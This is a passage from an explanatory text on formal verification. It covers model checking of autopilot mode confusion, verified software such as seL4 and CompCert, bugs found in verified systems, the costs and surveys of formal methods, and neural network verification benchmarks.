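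Rushby's last change made the autopilot ignore the capture button while levelling off, and Murφ then found no errors. The three variables have sixteen combinations of values, but the model can reach only seven. In the vertical speed, airspeed and hold modes, the capture can be armed or not, which gives six states, and the pilot's belief about it is always correct. The seventh state is levelling, in which the capture is always armed. Six events in each of seven states would make 42 steps, but Murφ checked 41 because the capture button does nothing in the levelling state.

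The agreement depends on the pilot knowing when a button press has had no effect, because in Rushby's final rule the pilot's belief doesn't change when the autopilot ignores the button. To know this, the pilot must notice the levelling mode, which the mental model was supposed to leave out. If the pilot thought the press had worked, the belief would change to "no capture" while the capture stayed armed, and the invariant would fail.

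### A forgetful pilot and a light

People also lose track of things they once knew. At David Dill's suggestion, Rushby added an event called "whoops", which can happen at any time and reverses the pilot's belief about whether a capture is in force. The pilot then remembers the wrong answer rather than merely forgetting the right one. Unsurprisingly, Murφ found many violations.

Rushby then added a cockpit light that is on exactly when the capture is armed, and had the pilot look at it before every action and correct the belief to match. The invariant still failed, since the belief is wrong between a "whoops" and the next look at the light. But Rushby argued that a wrong belief matters only when the pilot acts, because that is when the pilot has to predict what the aircraft will do. He replaced the invariant with a check after each of the pilot's four actions, and Murφ found no errors. He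 concluded that the repaired design would not surprise a forgetful pilot who follows the light, or a pilot who never forgets, with or without the light.

The MD-88 already had something close to this light, the window where the letters ALT disappeared. With the light and the habit added to Rushby's original rules, the sequence that surprised the captain passes the check. The autopilot disarms the capture and the light goes out. The pilot looks, corrects the belief and then selects vertical speed, knowing that the climb has no limit. In the simulator, the captain had a tenth of a second to do this. The model has no clock, so a light that goes out just before an action seems as useful as one that has been off for a minute.

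The example of the light also shows how quickly a designer can try out an idea once the model exists. Each of Rushby's runs took at most a quarter of a second, and he thought changing the model and reading the result would take minutes. Test pilots in a simulator behave more like real crews than a single variable does, but they can fly only a small fraction of the possible sequences.

### Looking for trouble without a pilot

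Other researchers examined the automation alone, for features that tend to confuse people. Leveson and her colleagues drew up six categories from past incidents:

- The system interprets the same input differently in different modes.
- It behaves inconsistently from one mode to another.
- It changes mode without an instruction from the operator.
- It limits what the operator can do.
- An action has side effects that the operator did not intend.
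- The operator gets too little feedback.

By the time of Rushby's paper, the list of specific features had grown to about 15. When the MD-88 levels off, it changes mode without an instruction, which is how Leveson and Palmer found the fault.

NASA Langley and Rockwell Collins wanted a machine to search for such features. Their example was a flight guidance system, which compares the aircraft's position, speed and attitude with the desired values and calculates how it should pitch and roll. Rockwell Collins had composed it from several real systems for business jets and small airliners, and it did not describe any product. Miller and Potts specified its modes in PVS and then tried to prove statements that they expected to be false. One was:

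```
valid state ∧ crew input → mode change
```

If this were true, the system would never ignore the crew. The proof failed, and each goal that PVS could not prove described an exception. Miller and Potts collected seven, such as pressing the go-around switch when the aircraft is already in go-around mode, or turning the vertical speed wheel when the flight director, which displays guidance to the pilots, is off. They added the exceptions to the statement and proved the amended version in a little over a minute. The proof showed that the list was complete for the model, and they could rerun it whenever the model changed.

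Even a complete list depends on the definition used to compile it. One of the seven exceptions is turning the wheel in pitch mode. In the full design this changes the angle at which the aircraft should fly, so the system doesn't ignore it. It appeared on the list because Miller and Potts had defined an ignored input as one that causes no change of mode. Butler and colleagues, reporting earlier on the same project, printed the statement with an extra "not" before "mode change", which reverses its meaning. This was probably a slip in the article, but the same slip would be easy to make in a specification.

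The same technique found three mode changes that can happen without an instruction from the crew. Excessive speed can turn on the flight director, and the navigation mode can lock on to a radio signal. The third is an internal step that occurs once the navigation mode has been armed for long enough. Miller and Potts doubted that this one should count, since a crew could hardly detect it.

They also connected an executable model to a mock cockpit and a diagram of the modes, so that pilots and engineers could press buttons and watch the result. The diagram was enough, without a theorem prover, to reveal an inconsistency that reviewers had missed in several inspections of the written specification. The lateral approach mode steers the aircraft while armed, but arming the vertical approach mode leaves another mode in control.

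Lüttgen and Carreno (1999), in *Analyzing Mode Confusion via Model Checking*, took the same flight guidance system and asked whether model checkers would do the job with less work. The system had 242 reachable states and 14 possible events, which makes 3,388 transitions. They used three checkers:

| Checker | Time | Main strength | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murφ | Under 2 seconds | A language close to ordinary programming, so the PVS model carried over easily | The model has to store the previous modes to detect a change |
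| SMV | Just over half a second | Temporal logic can refer directly to the next state | Its low-level language resembles a hardware description |
| SPIN | Under 2 seconds | It animates a counterexample and highlights the relevant line | The model has to store the previous modes, and SPIN crashed on the false statements after writing out its traces |

The model is so small that the times are weak evidence of which tool is fastest. The comparison with PVS is more useful, because a model checker's counterexample pinpoints the condition that violates a statement, while a failed PVS proof leaves a goal that the engineer has to interpret. Lüttgen and Carreno also found that the PVS work had wrongly counted some situations as ignored inputs. A NASA contractor had earlier failed to analyse a variant of this system in SPIN because it had too many states, and Lüttgen and Carreno suspected that the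 contractor's way of building the model was the cause.

Joshi and colleagues applied PVS and NuSMV to a larger version of the example. A committee of engineers, pilots and human factors specialists had classed roll mode as "off-normal", although it is a default mode, which the system enters when another mode ends. Pilots never select it directly. The team started with nineteen known ways into roll mode. Checking each one exposed exceptions, for instance when a pilot presses two buttons at once. The team then tried to prove that there were no other ways in, and the failed proof revealed two more. Neither was surprising in retrospect, but people who knew the specification well had missed them.

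They also looked for hidden modes, which change how the system responds but do not appear on the pilot's display. For example, pressing the flight director switch only sometimes turns off the mode display. This depends partly on whether the other pilot's flight director is on, which a pilot can see only by looking across at the other display. A related check was whether two different combinations of modes can ever look the same to the pilot. This compares two states that need not follow each other in time, which CTL cannot express, so they used PVS to prove that in their model different combinations always produce different displays.

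Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann also asked whether the displays show the pilot enough to predict what the automation will do. Rushby cites their example of an autopilot then in service whose displays could leave the pilot unable to predict the effects of certain actions. Even a pilot who remembers everything and understands the rules perfectly may be wrong in such a case. Training can't supply information that the cockpit doesn't show, so the remedy has to be a better display or a simpler machine.

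These methods find different things because they start from different information:

| Method | What the analyst must supply | What it finds |
|---|---|---|
| Leveson's list | A specification that people can read | Features that have confused operators before |
| Miller and Potts; Lüttgen and Carreno | Formal definitions of some of those features | Every case in the model that fits the definitions |
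| Joshi and colleagues | The same, and a description of the display | Every way into a mode, and modes the pilot can't see |
| Degani and Heymann | The machine's rules and its display | Actions whose results the pilot cannot predict |
| Rushby | A plausible mental model | Sequences after which belief and machine disagree |

A search for features produces long lists, and many entries are harmless. For example, every autopilot that levels off by itself changes mode without an instruction, and nobody would want to remove that feature. Rushby's method doesn't flag the ordinary change to levelling mode. It flags a problem only when a later action makes the pilot's expectation false. This makes its results easier to judge, but only if pilots hold the beliefs that the analyst has assigned to them.

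### How far to trust a modelled pilot

Rushby wrote that he had no idea whether his rules matched the real DC-9 or MD-88 autopilots, and that he meant only to explain the method. The surprise that made the example famous was known beforehand, so finding it again shows that the method can work but not that it would have found the fault first. The later surprises are better evidence. Two experts had written and examined the repair, yet nobody had reported the surprise it introduced. But these later surprises were found in a design on paper, and no one had shown that they existed in an aircraft.

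The mental model is also a guess. Rushby and colleagues proposed taking a generic model from training manuals, which are supposed to instil one, or from a simple requirement such as "this button should behave like a toggle". A model of one particular pilot's mind would show only what might confuse that pilot. Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, give a reason for caution about using a single generic model. They asked 202 airline pilots to explain five events in which automation behaved unexpectedly. The share of complete and correct answers ranged from 19 to 86 per cent, depending on the event. A pilot may be good at explaining an event afterwards but bad at predicting it in flight, or the reverse. But when about four in five pilots cannot fully explain an event, an analyst has little reason to assume that they all share the model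 in the manual.

Some confusions fall outside the model. The Flight Safety Foundation (2008) printed a DC-9 captain's account of a flight in February 2007. After the aircraft levelled at 34,000 feet, the first officer cleaned the autopilot panel with a wet wipe and accidentally switched the autopilot from altitude hold to a climb. In light turbulence, neither pilot noticed until an alert sounded at 34,250 feet. Rushby's model represents the pilot with one variable, which covers beliefs about the capture but not the pitch mode, so this event would not violate his invariant. To catch it, an analyst would have to anticipate the error and add a second belief and an accidental press to the model.

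Rushby noted that the method doesn't cover an operator who recalls the wrong mental model or has too much to attend to. The studies of the flight guidance system also left out the control laws that move the aircraft. Miller and Potts give the example of an Airbus A330 that crashed at Toulouse in June 1994 during a test of a simulated engine failure. The autopilot unexpectedly changed to its altitude acquisition mode, the only mode without protection against extreme pitch angles. An analysis of the mode changes alone could have found the transition but not the missing protection.

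If the checker finds a surprise, the designers can replay it in a simulator with real pilots. If the surprise came only from a wrong guess about the pilot's mental model, they have lost an afternoon. If the checker finds no surprises, they know only that this model of the autopilot doesn't contradict this model of a pilot. Rushby described the aim as refutation, looking for potential surprises rather than proving that there are none.

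Jan Bredereke and Axel Lankenau, computer scientists at the University of Bremen, complained that researchers used "mode confusion" with surprisingly different meanings, and offered a rigorous definition. They distinguished the machine from the user's mental model of it and reduced each to its safety-relevant part. Roughly, a mode confusion exists when, within those parts, the machine as the user perceives it can do something the mental model rules out, or can fail to do something the mental model requires.

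By this definition, a pilot who has never heard of the levelling mode is not confused as long as the aircraft stops where the pilot expects. The definition also separates three causes of confusion, each with a different remedy: the user may misperceive the machine, misunderstand its rules, or have left out a detail that turned out to matter for safety. The definition makes the comparison precise enough for a model checker, but a person must still decide what is relevant to safety and write down what the user believes.

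### Later work and the manufacturers

In *Murphi busts an altitude*, Palmer (1999) carried out his own Murφ analysis, which suggests that a human factors researcher could use such a tool. Matthew Bolton, Ellen Bass and their colleagues later modelled the steps of an operator's task, not just a single belief. Their software automatically generated mistakes, such as skipped or repeated steps, and a model checker searched for those that led to danger. This covers many more errors than "whoops", though every additional mistake adds states to search.

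Manufacturers took up parts of this work. Rockwell Collins later used model checking on the ADGS-2100 cockpit displays, and Miller was involved in both projects. But its engineers checked the display logic against requirements, which is closer to what Miller and Potts had done than to Rushby's comparison with a pilot's beliefs. As of 2026, there is little public evidence that any aircraft manufacturer routinely checks its autopilots against formal mental models. The obstacle is probably that a company would need engineers, pilots and psychologists to agree on what crews believe, and certification does not require the company to write those beliefs down as a state machine. Computing time cannot be the reason, since the examples ran in seconds on the machines of 1999.

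Miller and Potts reported that their mock cockpit provoked lively debate at every demonstration, but that the few pilots who saw it were noncommittal about using it in training. Miller and Potts suspected that the pilots would have been more interested in a model of an aircraft they flew.

Tony Lambregts, the FAA's specialist in automatic controls, wanted to change the automation instead. He blamed much of its complexity on designs in which the autopilot and autothrottle had developed separately, although pitch and engine power both affect an aircraft's speed and climb. Coordinating the two takes extra modes, and he argued that a single set of control laws for both could eliminate many of them. Rushby suggested judging such a redesign by finding the simplest mental model that still predicts the automation's behavior correctly and counting its states. If a pilot would need dozens of states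 to keep track of a climb, the designers should simplify the autopilot before they rewrite the manual.

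## Judging a finished proof: what it leaves out and what it cost

When Rushby's checker found no errors in the repaired autopilot, the result depended on his guess about what pilots believe. Every verification depends on choices of this kind, and anyone can examine them by asking three questions:

- Did the verifiers specify what the users wanted?
- Does the model match the real system and its surroundings?
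- What did the verifiers have to trust?

Any one of these three questions can have a bad answer even if the other two don't. The specification for the Core i7's precision flag was outdated, the Pentium's division table differed from the intended one, and Lean accepted false proofs because its kernel was faulty.

### Fetzer's objection

In 1988 the American philosopher James Fetzer argued that no proof can show that a physical machine will behave correctly. A proof can establish that a program will return the right answer if the processor carries out every instruction as its manual describes. Whether a particular processor does so depends on silicon and electricity, and people can find out only by observing it. Gleirscher, Foster and Woodcock (2018), in *New Opportunities for Integrated Formal Methods*, summarise his position as doubt that people can learn anything about how dependable a running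 program is by verifying a model of it.

Hoare's rules prove that the three-line program from the first section swaps two numbers. If a memory cell fails halfway through, the computer gives the wrong answer even though the proof is still valid.

Ten computer scientists protested to the journal that Fetzer had misrepresented what verifiers were trying to do. The logician Jon Barwise replied more calmly that the same gap exists wherever people apply mathematics. An engineer who calculates the load on a bridge also reasons about idealised steel. Gleirscher and colleagues take a similar view, citing Edward Lee and Marjan Sirjani, who recommend learning the limits of models instead of abandoning models. Adding detail to a model doesn't remove the gap, because the model eventually becomes as hard to understand as the machine itself.

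Fetzer was right that a proof alone cannot settle how a machine behaves, but "any knowledge" goes too far. If a program with a sound proof gives a wrong answer, the fault must be in the specification, an assumption or something the verifiers trusted, so there is far less to search. People can also test a processor once and use the evidence for every program that runs on it. His argument does rule out the unqualified claim that a product is "proved correct", which is roughly what the promoters of VIPER had told their customers.

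### The seL4 kernel

The operating system kernel seL4, which withstood the hackers on Boeing's helicopter, controls a computer's memory and decides which programs may communicate. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, gives these figures for the original project:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| C code | 8,700 lines |
| Verified C code | 7,500 lines |
| Assembly code, not verified | 600 lines |
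| Isabelle proof | 200,000 lines |
| Design, documentation, programming and proof | about 25 person-years |

The proof has about 27 lines for every verified line of C. It took 25 person-years, including new research and tool development that a second project would not have to repeat.

The main theorem, functional correctness, was finished in 2009. It relates the C code to an abstract specification, much as Hunt related his processor's gates to its instructions. For every step the C code takes, the specification allows a matching step. For example, if a program asks for memory it has no right to use, the specification requires the kernel to refuse and change nothing, so the C code must do the same. The theorem also rules out common C errors, such as writing beyond the end of an array, because no step in the specification matches them.

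Proving that the C code matches its specification is no use if the specification is bad, so the team also proved theorems about the specification itself. They showed, among other things, that a program cannot change or read another program's data without permission. These properties also hold for the C code. *Comprehensive formal verification of an OS microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes in detail all the proofs and the work of maintaining them as the kernel changed. A reviewer can judge a statement about permissions far more easily than a specification of every system call. But the theorem about reading data does not cover timing, so a program may still learn a secret by measuring how long the processor takes to do something, as the Spectre attacks showed.

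The model also leaves out parts of the machine. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* warns that faults may remain in the handwritten assembly, the code that starts the kernel, and the code that manages the processor's caches, all of which people have reviewed manually. The proofs also assume that the hardware works as documented and that devices with direct access to memory work correctly. A faulty network card could overwrite the kernel even if the C code were correct.

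The original proof also relied on the C compiler being correct. On some types of processor, an automatic tool now removes that reliance by proving, each time someone compiles the kernel, that the machine code matches the C. The user has to trust that tool instead, and must use compiler settings it supports.

### The CompCert compiler

CompCert, the compiler that Airbus has been adopting, is the result of a different approach. Its developers proved the compiler correct once, so nobody has to check its output for each program. Xavier Leroy, who led the work at INRIA, reported in 2009 that it had taken about 42,000 lines of Coq and three person-years, and that roughly three quarters of those lines were proof. The theorem has this form:

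```
if   CompCert turns source program S into machine code M
and  S has no undefined behaviour
then M does only what S allows
```

CompCert's correctness theorem does not cover programs with undefined behaviour. The 1999 C standard lists 191 kinds, such as signed integer overflow. The theorem also does not apply when CompCert rejects a program or crashes. A compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it, so users still have to try CompCert on the programs they need.

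The theorem is about hand-written formal descriptions of C and of each processor's instructions. Anyone relying on it has to trust those descriptions, as well as Coq, the steps that turn the Coq code into a running compiler, and whatever the proof doesn't cover. In 2011 the unproved parts included much of the front end, which reads the C program and works out its types.

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes three years of testing compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. Csmith avoids undefined behaviour, so each program has only one correct result, and each program prints a number that summarises its final variables. The researchers compiled the same program with several compilers and compared the numbers. If one compiler's number differed from the rest, that compiler was probably wrong. They reported more than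 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

CompCert was among them. It mishandled this function:

```
int bar (unsigned x) {
  return -1 <= (1 && x);
}
```

The expression in brackets is 0 or 1, and −1 is less than both, so the answer should be 1. CompCert returned 0. It would do this if it treated the numbers as unsigned, because −1 then becomes 4,294,967,295. This bug and five like it were in CompCert's unverified front end.

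Two other bugs came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor. CompCert produced an instruction containing the number −44,432, but the instruction's 16-bit field holds only −32,768 to 32,767. The description left out this limit because the developers expected the assembler, the next program in the chain, to reject any number out of range. It did, so these bugs stopped programs from being built instead of making them misbehave.

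Yang and colleagues found no errors in the verified part of CompCert, which optimises the program, although every other compiler they tested had bugs there. After they reported the bugs they did find, in the front end, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover more of it. By early 2011, about six years of processor time spent testing the new version with Csmith had found no case where it produced wrong code.

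This is good evidence, because Csmith was designed to find the kind of bug that the proof excludes. It is limited because Csmith did not generate floating-point numbers, strings or recursive functions, and because CompCert attempts fewer optimisations than GCC or LLVM and so has fewer chances to introduce bugs. Still, Fetzer had asked for observation, and these observations agreed with the proof.

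### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined software that lets several computers keep the same data even when machines crash and networks lose messages. They chose three verified research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They read the code and specifications, wrote test cases, and ran the systems on a simulated bad network and disk. They found 16 bugs:

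| Where the fault lay | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the connecting code was unverified, and its programmers had made wrong assumptions about the operating system. Verdi's server treated each network read as a whole request, so it crashed when a read returned only part of one. Verdi also periodically saved a copy of its data to disk, but it erased the old copy before safely writing the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data.

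One of Verdi's eight bugs is harder to classify. If one computer fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a function generated from verified code ran out of the memory set aside for function calls and crashed the server. The function was correct in Coq, where memory never runs out. Fonseca and colleagues assign the fault to the connecting layer, but it shows that verified code can fail when the model leaves out a resource limit.

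The fault in IronFleet's specification concerned repeated requests. Suppose a client asks the system to add 1 to a counter, gets no reply and asks again. The counter should go up by 1, but the specification also allowed 2. IronFleet's code handled repeats correctly, but when Fonseca and colleagues disabled that feature by changing seven lines, the verifier still accepted the program. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider it a bug, because they thought the application could handle repeats. They added a comment to the code to make this clear. This disagreement between experts over what the specification should guarantee is a reason to test specifications, much as chip engineers can test an assertion by breaking the design.

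The most alarming fault was in IronFleet's tools. The package contained incompatible libraries, which crashed the SMT solver. The verifier then printed that it had found no errors, followed by a message that the solver had died. Another tool used only the first message and reported success, so it would have accepted any program, even one that asserted "false". The solver's logic was not at fault, and the fix was to make that tool check the messages in a different order.

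During more than eight months of searching, Fonseca and colleagues looked specifically for errors in the protocols, the rules by which the computers reach agreement, and found none. They also sampled 555 bug reports from a year of reports on four widely used unverified systems. Twelve concerned protocols, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing totals, because the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users. But the location of the faults supports the proofs, because a fault in a verified part can survive only if a mistake in the specification or tools happens to hide it.

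The faults were also concentrated in a few hundred lines at the boundary of what each proof covers. The researchers built a set of tests for those lines that detects 13 of the 16 bugs. A company with a verified system and a limited testing budget should probably spend it on those lines.

### What the work cost

The blog post *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), from the seL4 team, puts the cost of designing, writing and proving the kernel at less than $400 a line, excluding one-off spending on tools. Pistachio, a similar kernel without a proof, cost a third to a half as much, which would be up to about $200 a line. The comparison is fairer than most because skilled university groups built both kernels, but it covers only two projects and comes from the seL4 team.

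Another doubtful figure comes from a 2012 article, which claimed that developing software this way cost 25 times as much as developing it with no quality checks. A contributor to the seL4 mailing list did not know where the factor came from, but noted that the total effort usually quoted at the time was about 25 person-years. He recommended using the 2014 paper by Klein and colleagues instead.

Railway companies have the longest commercial record with formal methods, using one called the B method. Engineers write an abstract specification and refine it in steps into a program, proving each step. In *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues, 2020), engineers at the French company ClearSy review 25 years of the method's use. For the driverless line 14 of the Paris metro, more than 110,000 lines of B became 86,000 lines of safety-critical Ada. They report that nobody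 found a bug in this software after the proof was complete, either in tests or in service since October 1998.

Proving a program correct takes considerable work. A typical automatic train-driving program produces 23,000 proof obligations. The tool proves 83 per cent of them without help, which leaves about 3,900 for people to prove. Companies recover some of this effort by reusing their models on later metro lines.

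The largest saving of time came from a more modest use, checking railway data. People used to need more than six months to check 100,000 items, such as the positions of signals, against 1,000 rules. After engineers had written the rules formally, a computer did the checking in minutes. This comparison leaves out the time spent writing the rules, but the same rules can be used for many railway lines.

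Lecomte and colleagues also describe failures, which makes their account more believable. With the chip maker STMicroelectronics, they developed a way to derive circuits from proved specifications. The circuits passed their tests, but no one bought the method, partly because it took up the time of the company's best people and one model took 190 attempts. They conclude that industry adopts a formal method only if a standard or customer requires it, or if it makes some task ten times faster. They also stress that B alone cannot show a train is safe, because the computer running the program can fail.

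### What surveys can show

Dan Craigen, Susan Gerhart and Ted Ralston published the first large survey of industrial use in 1993, based on twelve projects, including the shutdown software of a Canadian nuclear power station. In 2009 Jim Woodcock and colleagues collected questionnaires on 62 projects. In 92 per cent of them, participants said that formal methods had improved quality, though the people who judged the quality had usually chosen the method. Both surveys showed that companies were using the methods on real products, but not how often the methods succeed, because a team that gave up early has little reason to answer a questionnaire.

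Gleirscher and Marmsoler (2018), in *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering*, surveyed individuals rather than projects. They advertised an online questionnaire on mailing lists and professional networks between August 2017 and March 2019 and received 216 answers, from an estimated 1 to 2 per cent of the people they reached. Respondents mostly intended to use formal methods more in future, and Gleirscher and Marmsoler infer from this that respondents find the methods useful. Respondents also rated most of the known obstacles as moderate or tough, with large systems the toughest. Because 72 per cent had used the methods in a university, and only 36 of the 216 had never applied them in any field, the respondents were people already interested in formal methods, which makes the difficulties they reported more informative than their enthusiasm.

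Respondents said regulators had motivated them much less than private interest had. An engineer may learn a method out of curiosity but still need a regulator's demand before an employer will pay for it, which could explain why ClearSy's experience seems to contradict their answers.

Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that software failures cost the United States $1.56 trillion in 2022 and argue that such losses justify spending on verification. The estimate is rough (they also quote two figures for the world's spending on computing in 2018, $3.7 trillion and $6.3 trillion), and nobody knows what share of the losses proofs would have prevented. One of their examples is an English breast screening programme that failed to invite women for a final examination. The official report traced this to a mismatch between how the national specification and the computer system defined a woman's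 age. A proof that the software followed the system's definition would have succeeded without revealing that mismatch.

Accident records cannot supply the missing share either. Gleirscher and colleagues report on a sample of 377 incident reports from aviation, railways and other industries, which rarely described software faults or specification errors in useful detail. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that when verifiers find and correct a bug, the failure it would have caused never happens, so nobody can measure its cost.

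Controlled comparisons are few and old. In 1997 Shari Lawrence Pfleeger and Les Hatton studied an air traffic information system in which only some parts had been formally designed. Those parts needed fewer changes after delivery, but different people had built different kinds of component, so the method may not have been the reason. In 2002 Ann Sobel and Michael Clarkson compared lift programs written by student teams. All the programs from teams trained in formal methods passed a standard set of tests, while fewer than half of the others did. Critics objected that the trained students had chosen to take the extra courses and may have been more able or more eager to begin with.

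Neither study involved a machine-checked proof of a finished program. A convincing trial would give the same requirements to many professional teams, assign the method at random and count faults for years after delivery. No such trial appears to exist, probably because ten teams on each side, working on projects the size of seL4, would need hundreds of person-years.

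## Verifying AI systems

Before verification can start, someone has to describe the system, its environment and the property the system should have. We can compare the oven from the first section with a car that brakes by itself when a neural network detects a pedestrian in the camera image. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers, called parameters, that an automatic training process adjusts to fit examples.

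| | Oven | Braking car |
|---|---|---|
| System | Four states and two buttons | A fixed calculation with perhaps millions of parameters, none of which an engineer chose |
| Environment | The door moves only when someone presses the button | Every street, driver and kind of weather the car may meet |
| Property | The heater is never on while the door is open | The network detects every pedestrian, though nobody can define "pedestrian" in terms of pixels |

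The property is the hardest of these to supply. Engineers usually rely on labelled photographs instead of a specification, but the labels do not define the correct output for a new photograph. Engineers can also specify how the whole car should behave, for example by requiring it to keep a minimum distance from every object, and then work out which of the network's mistakes would violate this requirement. That requires a good model of the traffic. If the model lets other drivers do anything, the checker produces counterexamples in which they cause crashes that no braking system could prevent. If it allows only sensible driving, the proof does not cover cases where other drivers behave differently.

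Researchers have made the most progress on the network itself.

### Bounding a network's output

A network consists of layers of small units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by some of the network's parameters, adds the results and usually applies a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Most networks that people verify have no loops, so verifying them doesn't require finding a loop invariant, but it is still difficult because they have so many units.

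Here is a network with one input, x, which lies between −1 and 1:

```
y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)
```

Suppose the requirement is that y never exceeds 1. Interval analysis, which Astrée uses on flight software, finds that each unit outputs something between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too weak to prove the requirement, because the analysis doesn't track how the two units' outputs are related. Splitting on the sign of x takes this relationship into account. If x is positive or 0, the second unit outputs 0 and y = x. If x is negative, the first unit outputs 0 and y = −x. In both cases y is at most 1, so the requirement holds.

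Each unit whose input can have either sign may double the number of cases. With 300 such units there could be 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90. Many combinations are impossible (the two units above can't both output a positive number), and interval bounds often show that a unit's input can have only one sign. But Urban and Miné note that the general problem is NP-complete, like the problem SAT solvers work on.

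Verifiers can postpone the splitting by using straight lines. If a unit's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then:

```
ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)
```

In the example l is −1 and u is 1, so the first unit outputs at most (x + 1)/2 and the second at most (1 − x)/2. These add up to exactly 1, which proves the requirement without any cases. The lines work here because they keep track of x, which the intervals discard. They are not always enough:

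| Network, with x from −1 to 1 | Upper limit from intervals | From straight lines | After splitting on the sign of x |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The last column gives the true maximum of both networks. A practical verifier therefore propagates linear bounds through all the layers and splits a unit into cases only when the resulting bound is too weak.

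### Collision avoidance with 300 units

Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella made the first attempt to verify a neural network, using one with three hidden units. They approximated each unit's activation function in pieces. Urban and Miné report that making this approximation ten times more precise made the formula a hundred times larger.

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, an SMT solver with its own rules for ReLU. It searches for a run of the network that violates a given requirement. It first gives every variable a value, even if some of the values contradict each other, and then repairs the contradictions one at a time. If it has to repair the same unit too often, it splits that unit into its two cases. If no consistent set of values exists, the network satisfies the requirement.

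Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on ACAS Xu, an experimental collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system has 45 networks, each with 300 units in six layers. Each network takes five numbers describing the aircraft and a nearby intruder and scores five possible instructions, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. One requirement was that the system must not report that the aircraft is clear of conflict when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Reluplex needed several hours for such checks, and over two days in one case. By 2021 its successor, Marabou, could finish each within an hour.

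The result covers far more situations than any set of test flights, because the input region contains every combination of positions and speeds within its limits. But it applies to only one instruction at one moment. To prove that two aircraft never collide, the verifier would also need a model of how they move, how accurate their sensors are and whether they follow the instructions.

### What verifiers attempt in 2026

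ACAS Xu is now a standard exercise. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a contest between thirteen tools, in which the organisers allowed 116 seconds for each of 186 questions about it. The winner, α,β-CROWN, computes straight-line limits on graphics processors and splits units where necessary. Other sets of questions concerned larger or less familiar networks:

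| Subject | Parameters | What the tools try to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Wear of aircraft components | 60,000 to 262,000 | Predicted remaining life stays within an expected range |
| Questions to a chatbot | 4,000 | Every rewording of a question gets the same classification |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Slight changes to an image do not change its label |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | The same, for changes to between one pixel value and all 150,528 |

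The organisers set these questions, and a tool may run out of time on any of them. The number of parameters is also a poor guide to difficulty. If only one pixel can change, most units in a huge network may have inputs that never change sign.

The property in the last two rows is called robustness. It is popular because specifying it takes only a correctly labelled picture and a limit on how much each pixel may change, with no need to define a cat or a pedestrian. The proof covers that picture and every variation within the limit. The two vision transformers in the contest label only about 60 and 62 per cent of ordinary test images correctly, so proving robustness for one picture gives little assurance that they will label the next one correctly.

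The proofs for the chatbot questions cover only part of the problem. There are many ways to ask a chatbot whether it is a machine, and a small network has to recognise all of them. The proposers generated rewordings of each question and used a language model to turn each rewording into a list of 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box around these lists, and the tools had to prove that the network gives the right answer everywhere in the box. A rewording nobody generated may fall outside the box, and the proof does not check the language model that produced the numbers.

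One set of verification problems goes further towards specifying what a camera system should recognise. A trained network generates a picture of a vehicle at a chosen distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. Verification tools treat the two as one network and try to prove that the estimate stays close to the chosen distance. This gives "judge the distance correctly" a precise meaning, but only for pictures that the first network can generate. Because the first network serves as the model of the environment, someone has to check it against real roads.

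Verifiers can be wrong. VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. Because the correct answer is usually not known in advance, Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester contributed networks built from logical formulas whose answers he already knew.

Rounding causes a subtler problem, because many verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, while the computer that runs the network rounds every result. Earlier contests accepted counterexamples that violated a requirement only approximately, so the organisers could count both one tool's proof of a requirement and another tool's refutation of it as correct. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample's input must satisfy the original limits exactly. If its output comes within 0.0001 of violating the requirement, the tool keeps its points, but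 the counterexample does not count against another tool's proof.

A proof about a neural network with ideal numbers still holds when the numbers are rounded, as long as the proof leaves a margin larger than any possible rounding error. Hatfield-Dodds (2024) therefore goes too far in *Formal Verification is Overrated* when he argues that conclusions about ideal numbers are irrelevant to networks that use rounded ones. But the rounding error must be calculated, and Urban and Miné point out that even the exact methods usually don't do this.

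His objection about size is harder to answer. A very small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. The largest network in the 2026 contest has fewer than 150 million, and the vision transformers, whose design is closer to a language model's, have about 75,000. Even a much faster tool would need a property to prove, and nobody has a formal definition of a helpful or honest answer.

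### What aviation authorities ask for

A neural network cannot provide the traceability that DO-178C requires, because nobody can identify the parameters that fulfil a requirement such as "warn the crew when an intruder is ahead". In 2019, the engineering standards body SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee on the problem. Warwick reported in *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI* that the committee had found existing standards inadequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems.

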